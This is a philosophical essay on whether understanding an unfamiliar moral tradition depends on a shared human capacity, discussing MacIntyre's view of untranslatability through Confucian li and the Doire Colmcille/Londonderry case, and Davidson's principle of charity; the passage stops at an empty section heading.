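# Whether Learning an Unfamiliar Moral Tradition Requires a Universal Human Capacity

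## Moral languages, translation and what a learner must bring

Migrants, missionaries, anthropologists and readers of old books have all come to understand, to some degree, moralities other than the one they grew up with. Philosophers disagree about what makes this possible. Some think the learner draws on something that every human being has. Others think humans share nothing of the kind, or too little to explain how the learner succeeds. Much of the recent debate goes back to Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born moral philosopher. In books from the 1980s onward, MacIntyre argued that some moralities resist translation into the terms of others, and that an outsider has to learn them from within, as a "second first language". The problem was partly personal for him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, two conflicting systems of values shaped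 his early life: a Gaelic oral culture of farmers, fishermen and storytellers, and a modern culture of theories.

A moral tradition is a body of moral beliefs, practices, texts and standards of argument that a community carries through time, such as Confucianism or Aristotelian ethics. A moral language is the vocabulary a community uses to evaluate people and conduct, together with the practices that give the words their use. The definition includes practices because a learner can get very little from a word list alone. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, MacIntyre held that moral terms get a definite point from a society's beliefs and stories, such as the Homeric stories about the justice and injustice of the gods. People who lose the stories may keep the words but misunderstand one another when they argue.

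### A word without an English equivalent

Some evaluative words, such as "good" and "wrong", do little more than approve or disapprove, and philosophers call the concepts they express thin. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) gives kind, tactful, boorish and cruel as examples. To call a woman tactful is to praise her, but also to report something about how she handles other people's feelings, and honesty alone would not make her tactful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, ethicists became interested in such concepts partly because they seemed to bear on whether facts and values can be separated. If they cannot, a learner cannot grasp the descriptive part of a foreign moral word without the evaluative part.

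The Confucian term *li* is a thick concept with no single English equivalent. Translators have tried "ritual", "rites", "etiquette" and "propriety". *Li* refers at its core to the ritual institutions of the Zhou, the dynasty whose culture Confucius (551–479 BCE) wanted to revive. Eno (2015), in *The Analects of Confucius*, describes a range that runs from political protocol and court ceremony through religious rites and village festivals to everyday manners and a person's conduct when alone. The term also names a virtue, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Confucius explains as sensitivity to one's social place and willingness to play all of one's ritual roles.

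The *Analects* is a collection of sayings and scenes that Confucius's followers assembled over two or three centuries, so the Confucius in it is partly their creation. In Eno's translation, he leaves a village drinking party as soon as the old men with walking staffs have gone. He warns that valour without *li* leads to chaos and that reverence without *li* becomes a burden. He also cannot tolerate ritual without reverence or mourning without grief, so even a faultless performance falls short if the feeling behind it is wrong.

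One passage shows why *li* is hard for an outsider to learn. *Li* requires a ceremonial cap of hemp, but people now wear plain silk, and Confucius does the same because silk is thrifty. *Li* also requires bowing at the foot of the steps, but people now bow after climbing them. Confucius considers this arrogant and still bows below. Both changes break the old rule and both have become common practice, so neither "follow the rule" nor "follow the custom" would predict his two verdicts. Thrift does not always decide the matter either. When the disciple Zigong wanted to spare the sheep that a seasonal sacrifice required, Confucius answered, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "though you care about the sheep, I care about the ritual". Someone who has learned to write "ritual" wherever the Chinese has *li* has what MacIntyre called phrase-book competence, the ability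 to match foreign sentences with one's own for limited purposes, but this would not help them work out what Confucius would decide in these three cases.

### Three ways to fail

People often run together three different troubles that an outsider can have with *li*.

The first is untranslatability, where one language, as it stands, cannot express what another can. It comes in degrees. Eno leaves *li* and a few other terms in Chinese, gives others deliberately vague English names ("pattern" for *wen*, the forms of civilised behaviour), and translates a third group fairly directly while warning that the ranges of meaning do not quite match. Even place names can be untranslatable. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) quotes MacIntyre's example of a town in Ireland around 1700 that had two names, neither of which translated the other. Irish speakers called it Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove,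 which named a place with a continuous identity since 546. The English settlers' "Londonderry" named a seventeenth-century settlement, and using that name presupposed that the settlement was legitimate.

Readers can still come to understand a moral term that their own language lacks. Eno's readers have no English word for *li*, but they have a glossary, notes and about five hundred passages, and many of them presumably end up knowing fairly well what the word means. A text may also lack a word that its readers have, but this is weak evidence that it lacks the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* discusses the work of Erin Cline, who argues that the *Analects* has a concept of justice, though no word for it, because it contains worries about poverty, the distribution of wealth and fair-mindedness.

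Incomprehension is a more serious problem, in which the outsider cannot work out what the insiders mean or cannot see why anyone would care. Some writers hold that whole traditions can be incomprehensible to each other, so that the questions of one make no sense in the other. Samuel Fleischacker defends a milder view, that we sometimes understand other people just well enough to know that we do not understand them, as when they rank their interests differently and we cannot see why. A possible example is the Confucian and Daoist aim of becoming attuned to the order of the world, compared with the modern scientific interest in prediction and control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a fair doubt about this example, since even a reader who thinks attunement is a comforting illusion has already grasped what is comforting about it.

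Two traditions are incommensurable, in the strict sense, when there is no common standard by which they could be compared or their disputes settled. This can be so even for someone who understands both perfectly. MacIntyre gives the example of a person brought up in one community who becomes a member of another through migration or conquest. Such a bilingual person may understand both traditions, including the parts of each that cannot be translated into the other's language, and still be unable to say which is right where they conflict. They can only report that a claim seems true to one community and false to the other. The same problem can arise without any difficulty of translation, since two native speakers of English may agree on what "just" means in most cases and have no shared way to settle whether inheritance is just.

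Scholars still dispute whether Confucians and Aristotelians are in this position. MacIntyre thought they were. According to Sim (2009), in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle*, MacIntyre held that the two traditions agree about some virtues but that each has its own standards of interpretation and explanation. Slingerland (2013), in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, replies that their accounts of how a person cultivates a good character have a similar structure, which gives the two some common measure. Fuller, in *Incommensurability*, summarises MacIntyre as holding that incommensurability is real but that there are rational ways to overcome it.

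The three problems need different remedies. A missing word needs a loan word or a long footnote. Missing standards call for argument, or possibly for new standards. The question of a universal human capacity mainly concerns incomprehension, because it is about what allows an outsider to get from puzzlement to understanding.

### Five things a learner might bring

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist meeting a speaker of a wholly unknown language, with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other rabbits, and once in front of an owl, and noting whether the speaker agrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the answers fit "undetached rabbit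 part" just as well, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the speaker's behaviour did not single out "rabbit", so whatever made it the natural first guess came from the linguist.

The learner would have to bring more to *li*. If she watches a man bow at the foot of some steps, the word might stand for the bow, the place, the man's rank, his respect for his host or the fact that his grandfather did the same. "Universal human capacity" could refer to at least five things that might help her.

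One candidate is a general ability to learn languages. Children pick up the words the people around them use, including moral words, and adults keep some of this ability. If this ability alone is enough, then learning *li* is the same kind of task as learning the Chinese word for "bucket", and no specifically moral capacity needs to be universal.

A second candidate is a child's ability to perceive, feel and respond to things before it can talk. The early Confucians disagreed about this. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, held that human nature contains sprouts of goodness, and pointed to the compassion that anyone would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well. Xunzi, a century later, replied that our natural dispositions get us into trouble and that people invented ethical norms to avoid it. On Mencius's view, a foreigner who comes to study *li* already has the beginnings of what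 it cultivates, while on Xunzi's view the foreigner starts with mostly appetites and needs long training.

Another candidate is imaginative insight into other minds, the ability to work out how things look and feel to someone else, including someone whose feelings one does not share. This candidate is attractive for *li* because *li* requires mourners to actually grieve. Two mourners may go through the same motions when only one of them is grieving, and so only one is mourning properly. A learner who could notice only the motions would miss this difference.

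A learner also shares needs and interests with the people whose tradition it is. Every human life includes birth, dependence on others, appetite, danger and death, and much of *li* deals with these. When a friend died with no family to make the arrangements, Confucius said that the coffin should be prepared at his own home. A reader can see what problem this solves without a Zhou upbringing. The philosopher David Cooper goes further and argues that we could not recognise a set of beliefs as moral unless they concerned such things as welfare, suffering and security.

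The last candidate is shared standards of reason, such as a dislike of contradiction and a sense of when one consideration supports another. Confucius gave reasons for accepting the silk cap and for refusing the bow at the top, and a learner who cannot follow reasons can only memorise the conclusions. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that people everywhere share a standard of consistency. It is much less clear whether they also agree on what counts as a good reason for action, and MacIntyre denies that they do.

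None of the five may explain how people learn an unfamiliar morality. Perhaps each learner relies on whatever overlap exists between her own morality and the new one, and that overlap is different for every pair of moralities. An adult who starts learning *li* has already learned one morality. All people might have that in common without sharing any moral content.

### Distinctions the question depends on

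A capacity may be necessary for learning a moral tradition without being sufficient, just as breathing is necessary but not sufficient for speaking Chinese. If psychologists showed that babies everywhere respond to another's distress, they would establish that the response is universal, but not that a student of *li* relies on it, still less that it is enough for her to understand the difference between the cap and the steps. People who claim that understanding rests on a common humanity often move from one of these conclusions to the next without further argument. People who deny it can make a similar mistake. Deep differences between cultures show that a shared capacity does not produce a morality unaided, but that capacity may still be necessary for learning one.

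A capacity may also be universal among humans without being unique to them. Dogs notice a raised voice, and many animals feel pain and fear. If learners begin to understand an unfamiliar morality through capacities like these, they rely on something humans share with other animals. Shared standards of reason, or the full ability to learn a language, would be better candidates for something distinctively human. Evidence that other animals have a capacity therefore does not count against its role in moral learning, but only against the further claim that what lets people understand each other's moralities also sets humans apart from everything else.

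The word "understanding" needs care too, because understanding a value, accepting it and judging it are three separate achievements. Someone understands *li* to the extent that she can apply the word to new cases roughly as Confucians would and give the reasons they would give. She accepts it if she takes it as a guide for her own conduct, and she judges it when she reaches a verdict on whether it is a good way to live. The Mohists, early rivals of the Confucians, lived among people who practised *li* and argued with its defenders. They regarded it, as Eno puts it, as "wasteful extravagance". It is hard to believe that they had simply failed to learn the word. A small boy whose parents make him bow at the foot of the steps may be the opposite case, since he can accept the practice before he understands much of it. (Some philosophers do hold that nobody fully grasps a thick concept without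 sharing its evaluation, at least in imagination.)

People can also accept the same value to different degrees. When Confucius's student Cengzi was near death, he told his own students to look at his hands and feet. He had kept his body whole all his life, as a duty to the parents who gave it to him. Many modern readers believe in gratitude to parents and can see how it leads to Cengzi's thought, but they would give that gratitude far less weight than he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts such differences in emphasis on shared values among the more important moral differences between cultures. Someone who asks only whether two communities have the same values can easily miss these differences.

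The main positions differ over which of the five candidates the learner needs, and how much of it. MacIntyre holds that she must learn the new moral language from within, not through her old one. Donald Davidson's principle of charity holds that she can interpret people only if she already shares most of their beliefs. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thinks she can understand remote values through imagination, because they are still ends that a human being could pursue. Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science, starts from birth, death and sexual relations, which every society has to make sense of. Martha Nussbaum argues that all cultures face the same areas of experience, such as bodily appetite and the fear of death, and that their virtues are competing answers about how to act well in them. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thinks an outsider can read a people's words, images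 and customs without sharing their inner life. Hans-Georg Gadamer describes understanding as a conversation in which the learner's own assumptions shift. Charles Taylor wants the learner to work out a language of contrast that presents both ways of life as human possibilities. Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religion and ethics, thinks people can extend their existing moral vocabulary piece by piece, without a universal foundation.

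## MacIntyre's view that an adult must learn as a child does

In chapters 18 and 19 of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that an outsider has to learn the language of an unfamiliar moral tradition roughly as a child learns a first language. He thinks nobody can learn it the way most adults begin a foreign language, by matching phrases to ones they already know, such as "good morning" or "how much is this?", and building new sentences out of their old ones. The chapters follow a long history of four traditions of thought about justice, which Lutz lists in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (2019) as the Aristotelian, the Augustinian, the Scottish and the liberal.

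### The phrase book and the second first language

By a "second first language," MacIntyre means a language that someone learned later in life but understands without translating, as native speakers do. Someone with only phrase-book competence still translates in her head.

Samuel Cooper (2015), in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry*, a master's thesis at the University of York, illustrates the difference with a stranger who needs a taxi from the station to a hotel. Her purpose determines how much she has to understand. She needs "hotel" and "how much?", but not the driver's opinion of hotels. MacIntyre accepts that phrase-book competence can carry people through quite complicated exchanges. It is not enough for jokes, poems, or remarks that look simple but have some emotional or symbolic weight. Almost anything in the speakers' lives could matter to what such a remark means,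 so the stranger can no longer rely on her own purposes to work out what is relevant and has to let the community show her.

MacIntyre's example of an adult who learns as a child does is an anthropologist who goes to live in another culture and becomes "a child all over again". A child cannot learn its first language by pairing foreign sentences with its own, because it has none yet. The anthropologist already has a language, but she puts it aside and learns by joining in. This fits MacIntyre's description, in the same part of the book, of the mind as an activity in which people identify, sort and name things by touching, grasping, pointing and answering one another. On this view, a student of *li* would learn the word along with the bowing. She would bow in the wrong place, be corrected, and eventually notice for herself when a bow was out of place.

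Cooper doubts there is a sharp line between phrase-book competence and fluency. Learners usually pass through the phrase-book stage on their way to fluency, and fluent speakers still use stock phrases to buy a ticket. He prefers to treat the two as elements of competence that a speaker can have in different proportions. That seems right, and it means few adults will ever learn purely as a child does.

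For MacIntyre, a learner has mastered a language when she can use its words in new ways. Competent speakers can take an expression from one kind of sentence to a notably different kind, and may then invent a third. MacIntyre calls this "knowing how to go on and go further" and regards it as "the badge of elementary linguistic competence". English speakers do it with "brave". A soldier under fire is brave, and so, in a slightly different sense, is a patient who jokes before an operation. When a guest announces that he will drive home over the mountains in the snow, his host may say "that's brave" and mean that it is stupid. A phrase book could list all of these uses, but native speakers would also understand at once if someone called a choice of wallpaper brave, even if they had never heard the word used that way. A learner passes MacIntyre's test if she can come up with such a remark herself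 and make people laugh.

The test is harder in a moral language. In "Relativism, Power and Philosophy" (1985), MacIntyre writes that speakers can extend their words in this way because they share a stock of texts and stories to allude to. Even abstract concepts such as courage and justice keep some meaning from the particular stories they came from. Confucius extended the use of *li* when he accepted the silk cap, and a student would have needed to know many of his earlier verdicts to predict the next one.

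It is less clear who should judge the test. Native speakers are the obvious choice, but they may let a foreigner's mistakes pass out of politeness or reject a good new use. Cooper notes that MacIntyre sometimes seems to rely on the community's verdict, but more often on that of a master of the tradition. Cooper adds that a community can fail to recognise real progress. This is a serious problem for reformers, but a smaller one for ordinary learners, who only have to apply the tradition's words to cases their teachers have not covered.

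Because competence involves all this, MacIntyre thinks that only a person at home in both languages can tell what is untranslatable. An English speaker with a phrase book will assume that any English sentence the book gives her translates the foreign one, and if the book gives none, the foreign sentence is only noise to her. Davidson's objection to the idea of untranslatability starts from cases of the second sort. MacIntyre replied to another critic, the philosopher John Haldane, that each language has its own standards of what makes sense and of good translation. A version that satisfies speakers of one language may therefore strike speakers of the other as wrong, and only someone who has both as first languages will notice.

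MacIntyre also suggests that such a person could check a translation by translating it back and seeing whether the original words return. Cooper finds this highly questionable and offers Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" as a counterexample. A translator can clearly translate it well or badly, but it is hard to say what would count as getting it right.

### Doire Colmcille and Londonderry

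The 1985 paper describes someone in exactly this position, a person in Ireland around 1700 who belongs to both the Irish and the English communities. Chopra's *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant* quotes at length a passage in which MacIntyre describes people who speak one language to the older members of their family and village, and another to outsiders who want to draw them into a different way of life. Economic and social pressure may eventually force such a person to choose one of the two for good. MacIntyre says that in some times and places this is much more than a choice between languages, because using either one means taking for granted a view of the cosmos, of how local law and custom fit into it, and of how people are related to their community and to the land.

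MacIntyre discusses a town with two names, Doire Colmcille and Londonderry. A phrase book that paired them would get a traveller to the right place. MacIntyre considers a stranger who asks the way to Londonderry and knows nothing of its history. He argues that the stranger's use of the name is parasitic on its use by the people who gave it, so the stranger's ignorance does not make the name neutral.

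"St Columba's oak grove" looks like a better translation because it gives the literal sense. It would also pass MacIntyre's check, since a bilingual who put it back into Irish would presumably come up with Doire Colmcille. But back-translation can apparently succeed while missing what MacIntyre cares about most. An English speaker who learned the phrase would know what the Irish words mean, but she still wouldn't have a name under which her own community had recognised the place for centuries.

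The dispute over land goes deeper. Suppose that a settler fences a field outside the town. In the settlers' terms this is an act of first acquisition, because nobody owned the field and so anyone could make it his private property. In Irish terms it is an illegitimate seizure. *More about MacIntyre* quotes the reason, which is that the field belonged to nobody "because it is what cannot ever be made into private property", as with common land. Both communities would agree to the sentence "this land belonged to nobody". A translator who tested only that sentence, as Quine's linguist tested "Gavagai", would record perfect agreement and miss the dispute.

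The bilingual could try to put the Irish complaint into the settlers' English by saying that the man stole the field. When a settler asks whom the man stole it from, she has to answer that it did not belong to anyone, which sounds to the settler as if she has given up her case. MacIntyre claims more generally that people can state each community's beliefs in the other's language clearly enough for the other side to assess them, but that the restatement turns them into beliefs the other side is bound to reject. The bilingual knows that the complaint made sense before she translated it, but the settler has no way of knowing this.

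Understanding both sides does not tell her who is right. MacIntyre thinks relativism is a rational response to this predicament, though he also thinks there are ways past it. Chopra, a bilingual immigrant and naturalised citizen, recognises himself in the description. He reports that the incommensurability of different worlds seems to people like him an inescapable part of their lives. He admits that his sympathy for relativism does not come purely from assessing the arguments. As one man's testimony, this is better evidence that the predicament exists than that MacIntyre has diagnosed it correctly.

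A modern reader may object that she has followed both sides of the dispute in English, without learning any Irish. MacIntyre expected this objection, and says that modern languages can represent a great variety of beliefs because their everyday use depends on few shared beliefs and no canonical texts. *More about MacIntyre* explains that he thinks this flexibility has a drawback, since people who share so little background cannot settle their major disagreements. The objection has some force against his view of learning, because a reader can find out in her own language, without becoming a child again, why the Irish objected to the fence. But she has not learned to judge new cases as they would. She could not say confidently whether they would have objected to a mill on the river, or what they would have said about a neighbour who helped to build the fence for wages.

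The person in the Irish case is already fluent in both languages, and may have spoken both since childhood. The case therefore shows what a fluent person could notice, but not how an adult becomes fluent. MacIntyre's model of an adult who does so is Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who worked within Augustine's Christian tradition and also mastered Aristotle's philosophy. On Cooper's reading, MacIntyre credits Aquinas with inventing ways to say in one tradition what people could previously say only in the other. For MacIntyre, then, untranslatability is usually temporary. It holds between two languages at a certain stage of their history, and a sufficiently gifted speaker can overcome it.

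Aquinas, however, resembles a child much less than the anthropologist does. He read Aristotle in Latin translation and learned through books and lectures, first as a student and then as a teacher. He never lived among ancient Greeks, who might have corrected his mistakes. If he acquired a second first language, then it is possible to do so without joining in a community's daily life.

### What dogs and infants can do without words

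These arguments describe how a child does not learn, but they leave open what a child brings to learning. MacIntyre approached that question from another direction in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), which a review traces to lectures he gave to the American Philosophical Association in 1997. In those lectures he asked why it matters what human beings have in common with other intelligent animals, and why moral philosophers should pay attention to vulnerability and disability. In *After Virtue* (1981) he had defended an ethics close to Aristotle's while rejecting the biology behind it, but *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* notes that he later admitted he could not simply ignore biology, even if parts of Aristotle's were wrong.

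Humanum Review's *i am my animal body* retells one of MacIntyre's examples, in which a dog barking at a tree stops and runs towards the neighbour's yard because it has seen and smelled the cat run there. MacIntyre says the dog has distinguished what is true from what is no longer true, since it took the cat to be in one place and now takes it to be in another. He concludes that we can credit the dog with a belief, although it has no words to express one.

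The behaviour alone does not prove this, since snails and jellyfish also react to changes around them. Davidson had denied that creatures without language have beliefs, partly because we could never say exactly which beliefs to attribute to them. A cat that picks one toy out of several might be choosing it for the colour, or because it looks most like a mouse. MacIntyre's better argument is that human beliefs are often just as hard to pin down. A man may avoid a certain kind of food or travel for years. He may believe that it is always dangerous, that it sometimes is, or only that it might be. Perhaps neither he nor his friends could say which, but we do not conclude that he has no belief.

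Infants start from the same kind of recognition as a dog. For this reason MacIntyre prefers to call dolphins and chimpanzees "prelinguistic" rather than "nonlinguistic". Patheos' *The Mark of Man* explains that he sees these earlier capacities as the basis for language, which then lets people describe and communicate what they could already distinguish. Social Science Library's *Humans as Contrasted with, Humans as Included in the Class of Animals* summarises a chapter in which he compares a child who learns to say "It hurts" with a dog that learns to sit. The child's early exchanges with other people grow into an ability to recognise what they intend.

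MacIntyre adds that adults keep these capacities. Even people who can put their perceptions into well-formed sentences "still rely in very large part" on the kinds of recognition and attention they had before they could talk. This claim matters most for adult learners, such as anthropologists, who can use these capacities only if they still have them.

In these passages about cats, food and pain, MacIntyre argues that infants and some animals have beliefs, and that adult thinking grows out of such beliefs. Claiming that infants or animals have moral beliefs, or that anyone uses this kind of recognition to learn a second morality, would go beyond this argument.

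### How Cooper joins the two accounts

Cooper makes the link with translation because he sees a gap in MacIntyre's theory. If traditions have different conceptual schemes, systems of concepts through which they grasp the world, then there should be something for these schemes to organise. It cannot be raw, shapeless experience, because Davidson has a strong argument that nobody can make sense of concepts organising that. If it is the ordinary world of boots and trees that everyone already talks about, the schemes cannot differ very much.

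Cooper finds a third possibility in how a small child experiences the world. A toddler recognises things, connects causes with effects, and sees what she might do next. Her grasp is vague and she has few words for it, but it already has considerable structure. Cooper argues that nobody could learn a language without these capacities, and that a tradition's concepts stay connected to the world because adults continue to use them.

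To explain how the capacities work, he turns to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who used the word "motivation" for a relation that is neither a cause nor a reason. Someone who reaches for a heavy book prepares her arm for the weight before she touches it. She hasn't reasoned about the weight, but she prepares because the book looks heavy to her, and a description that mentioned only the light striking her eye would leave that out. According to Cooper, a child who hears a new word and an adult learning a second first language are both motivated in this sense to take one thing rather than another as what prompted the word. The body supplies the starting point. Before they can put it into words, people have some sense of what is big or small, what suits a human hand, and what is "dangerous or terrifying or kind". This might also explain why Quine's linguist guesses "rabbit" and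 not "undetached rabbit part".

Cooper gives an example of how someone could acquire a concept this way. A woman standing in a wood sees beech trees and nettles. Then someone asks her to imagine a nuthatch, a small woodland bird, moving about in its usual way, and she begins to see hiding places. Before, these were part of the background, and she did not see them as things at all. She can also be wrong about them, because only some hollows would hide a nuthatch. Cooper thinks that adults often learn new concepts like this, through practice and guidance, and that an adult who does so is "once again in the position of a child". A settler in Ireland who learned from his neighbours in this way might come to see a fence as something in the path of their cattle well before he had any theory of common land.

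Cooper also uses Merleau-Ponty to explain going on and going further. Some speech relies on meanings the listener already has, and some creates a new meaning that she must find or make to understand it. New meanings become habits, which people then build on. Similarly, an archer has to think about her stance at first, but once it becomes a habit, she can start to refine it.

Cooper acknowledges that this goes well beyond what MacIntyre says. He thinks MacIntyre's answers to these questions are not entirely satisfactory, and he offers his own as a supplement. He aims to show how traditions can differ deeply and still be about one world. He does not present the result as proof that all human beings share a moral capacity.

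### From the child to a universal capacity

It is tempting to take that further step, and the materials for an argument are there:

1. Adults learn an unfamiliar moral tradition as children learn their first one.
2. Children learn their first one by means of capacities that they have before they can speak.
3. Those capacities do not depend on the tradition a child is born into.
4. So an adult who learns an unfamiliar tradition relies on something universal.

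MacIntyre asserted in 1988 that an adult must learn as a child does. In 1999 he described the pre-linguistic capacities and said that adults still use them. One can naturally infer that these capacities do not depend on a tradition, since his examples include dogs, which do not belong to one. The conclusion about adult moral learning is also an inference, and it is in slight tension with much of what he wrote elsewhere. Lutz quotes his remark that there are "rationalities rather than rationality", and justices rather than justice, and stresses that for MacIntyre there is no neutral standpoint of reason from which to judge between traditions. The two positions are compatible, since people might all start with the same powers of noticing and responding and then learn from their communities what counts as a good reason. But a reader who cites MacIntyre as a believer in a universal moral capacity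 credits him with more than he claimed.

The comparison between adults and children is the weakest part of the argument, mainly because the word "as" suggests that they learn in the same way. MacIntyre mainly argues that neither the child nor the anthropologist learns by matching sentences with sentences, which does not show that they use the same means. An adult has means that an infant lacks. She knows that words have meanings, she knows what a promise is, and she can ask whether it would still be *li* to bow to a younger man. Cooper himself notes that the child is learning its entire scheme at once, with little idea that it is learning, whereas the adult has to be able to make sense of what she is doing, so the new concepts must bear some relation to the ones she has.

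An adult's responses have also had years of training. In *After Virtue*, as Cooper reports it, MacIntyre holds that people already carry one or more traditions, with their standards of excellence, by the time they make their first genuine moral decisions. A settler who grew up among hedges and title deeds may look at a new fence and see good management. An Irish girl of five may be alarmed by it because the adults around her are alarmed. He cannot return to her starting point just by deciding to. He may reach her view by quite another road, though. England had common land too, and English villagers had rioted when landlords enclosed it. If he remembers that, he can understand his neighbours through his own tradition, and what he relies on is the overlap between two particular moralities. (The same history suggests that the gap between the two languages may have been smaller than MacIntyre's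 example implies.)

The comparison still holds in a more modest form. Where translation and analogy both fail, an adult has little choice but to watch, imitate and accept correction, as a child does. Whether adults who learn this way become as competent as native speakers is a question for studies of adult learners.

A child learning her first words clearly relies on pre-linguistic capacities, since she has no language to learn them with. Cooper describes a girl of about two who was matching objects by colour and naming them. Every so often she put a yellow object with the blue ones, and each time her mother corrected her she looked astonished and moved it. She was learning by looking, acting and being corrected. Children learn most moral words later, when they can already talk. They learn "justice" or *li* partly from explanations and stories, as MacIntyre's own emphasis on canonical texts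 implies. So even in childhood, the capacities that the girl used to sort colours may play only a small part in learning a morality.

The claim that these capacities are independent of any tradition is plausible for newborns but soon becomes doubtful as they grow. Cooper, following Merleau-Ponty, holds that people learn their emotional responses from one another, including their sense of what is outrageous, funny or beautiful, and that very little of the meaning that guides them in daily life was there at birth. Infants everywhere may be equally able to learn outrage, but their families teach them what to be outraged by, and may begin before they can talk. An adult who uses her sense of outrage to understand a foreign morality is therefore relying on something her own community helped to form. Cooper's appeal to Merleau-Ponty gives some support to the view that adults and children learn in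 similar ways, but it also casts doubt on the idea that the capacities they learn with are unaffected by culture.

Even if all the premises are true, they show rather little about morality, because a capacity that people need to learn any language may supply no moral content. The settler and his neighbour can both see that the field was open and no longer is, as could a dog that used to run across it. Neither man could learn the other's word for what has happened without noticing this change, so the capacity is necessary. But both men notice the same change and still disagree about whether the fence is a wrong.

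MacIntyre's interest in vulnerability could be a starting point for finding more moral content in what infants share. Infants in every tradition depend on other people for food and protection, and Cooper includes danger and kindness among the things that people grasp before they have concepts for them. If that is right, a newcomer to the town in 1700 could recognise that an old farmer at the fence was frightened and that the settler had not been kind to him. She would then have a reason to ask what was wrong, but she would still need the farmer, or someone who spoke his language, to teach her why he regarded the fence as an injustice and not just bad luck.

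## Davidson's view that interpreting anyone requires shared beliefs and values

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought we can find out what people mean only by taking most of their beliefs to be true and most of their wants to make sense. To see that the old farmer is frightened, the newcomer must already agree with him about a good deal. She must also assume that he can see the fence, that he wants his cattle to eat, and that he knows the settler could harm him. Davidson argued that if we could translate none of the sounds a people made, we would have no reason to think they were speaking. If he is right, a learner has a great deal to start from. His view would also be awkward for MacIntyre, who needs some traditions to resist translation.

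### Why a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues against the idea that different peoples understand the world through different systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes. He ties schemes to languages, so that two peoples have different schemes only if their languages do not translate into each other. He then asks whether we can make sense of a language we could not translate at all.

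A very short argument concludes that we could never have evidence of a language we cannot interpret. Any evidence that we cannot interpret some activity as language is also evidence that the activity is not speech. Davidson thinks this is true, but he does not want simply to stipulate it. One reason to accept it is that speech and belief are closely connected. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright intentionally presents himself as believing it. We could hardly attribute such a specific belief to a stranger if we could not translate a word he said, and without beliefs and intentions of that kind, the sounds he made would not be speech.

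A defender of untranslatable languages might argue for one through a chain of translations. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian cannot be translated into English. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If he told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him. This objection seems hasty, because if our translations of Saturnian had worked well for years, we would have fairly good reason to believe him. MacIntyre's bilingual in Ireland is in the Saturnian's position, since she tells the settlers, in English they understand, that something in Irish cannot be translated into English.

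The rest of the argument concerns what a scheme is supposed to do. Philosophers usually say that it organises the world or our experience, or that it fits the evidence. Davidson points out that nobody could organise a closet without arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Similarly, a language that organised experience would have to pick out events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe. It would then be very like our language, and we could translate much of it.

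Davidson thinks that saying a scheme fits all the possible evidence only means that it is true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but that we cannot translate. He objects that we do not understand truth in a foreign language independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski had required that a theory of truth for a language yield, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the German sentence. This requirement may not support Davidson's conclusion, though, because it concerns how we state what makes a foreign sentence true. Someone in 1700 could sensibly have supposed that there were truths of physics that no language of the time could state.

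### Partial failure and the principle of charity

Davidson's argument about partial failure is easier to accept. Two people watch a ketch sail by, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. She may have misjudged the smaller mast's position. If her eyesight is good and her view is clear, though, she probably uses "yawl" for boats that her companion calls ketches. He can weigh these two explanations only because he assumes that she sees a boat passing and admires it.

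The same is true of evaluative words. A guest leaves a party without speaking to his host, and someone says, "How polite." She may have missed what happened, or be sarcastic, or come from a place where a quiet exit spares the host trouble. Considering these possibilities requires assuming that she knows what a guest is and that hosts can be offended.

An interpreter who starts from nothing may know only which sentences a speaker holds true. He holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, so she must work out both from the same evidence. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. She assumes that the speaker is right about most things by her own standards, and takes each sentence to mean whatever would make it true in the circumstances where he accepts it. Davidson insists that she has no choice: "Charity is forced on us". She can still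 find him mistaken, especially where poor light or what his society has taught him would explain the mistake. The method is meant to make disagreement possible, since people can disagree only about something they both have in mind.

It is hard to say how much agreement this requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on comparative philosophy, Davidson later explained that interpreters should optimise agreement, meaning they should find the right sort and not simply the most. The entry objects that the principle itself then needs interpreting. Henry Richardson asks, for instance, whether a charitable translator of *The Prince* should bring Machiavelli closer to our opinions or leave him as provocative as he may have meant to be. "Our opinions" is also an unclear standard, because we disagree with one another about what to believe and value.

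Davidson also denies a sharp line between differing in concepts and differing in opinions. When the Irish farmer and the settler draw opposite conclusions from "this land belonged to nobody", a translator may say that they have different concepts of belonging, or that they share one concept and disagree about common land. On Davidson's view, no evidence could force the translator to choose between these descriptions. MacIntyre's argument depends on the choice mattering, because he thinks a translator who reports a simple difference of opinion has already failed to convey the Irish side of the case.

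### How two speakers fix on the same thing

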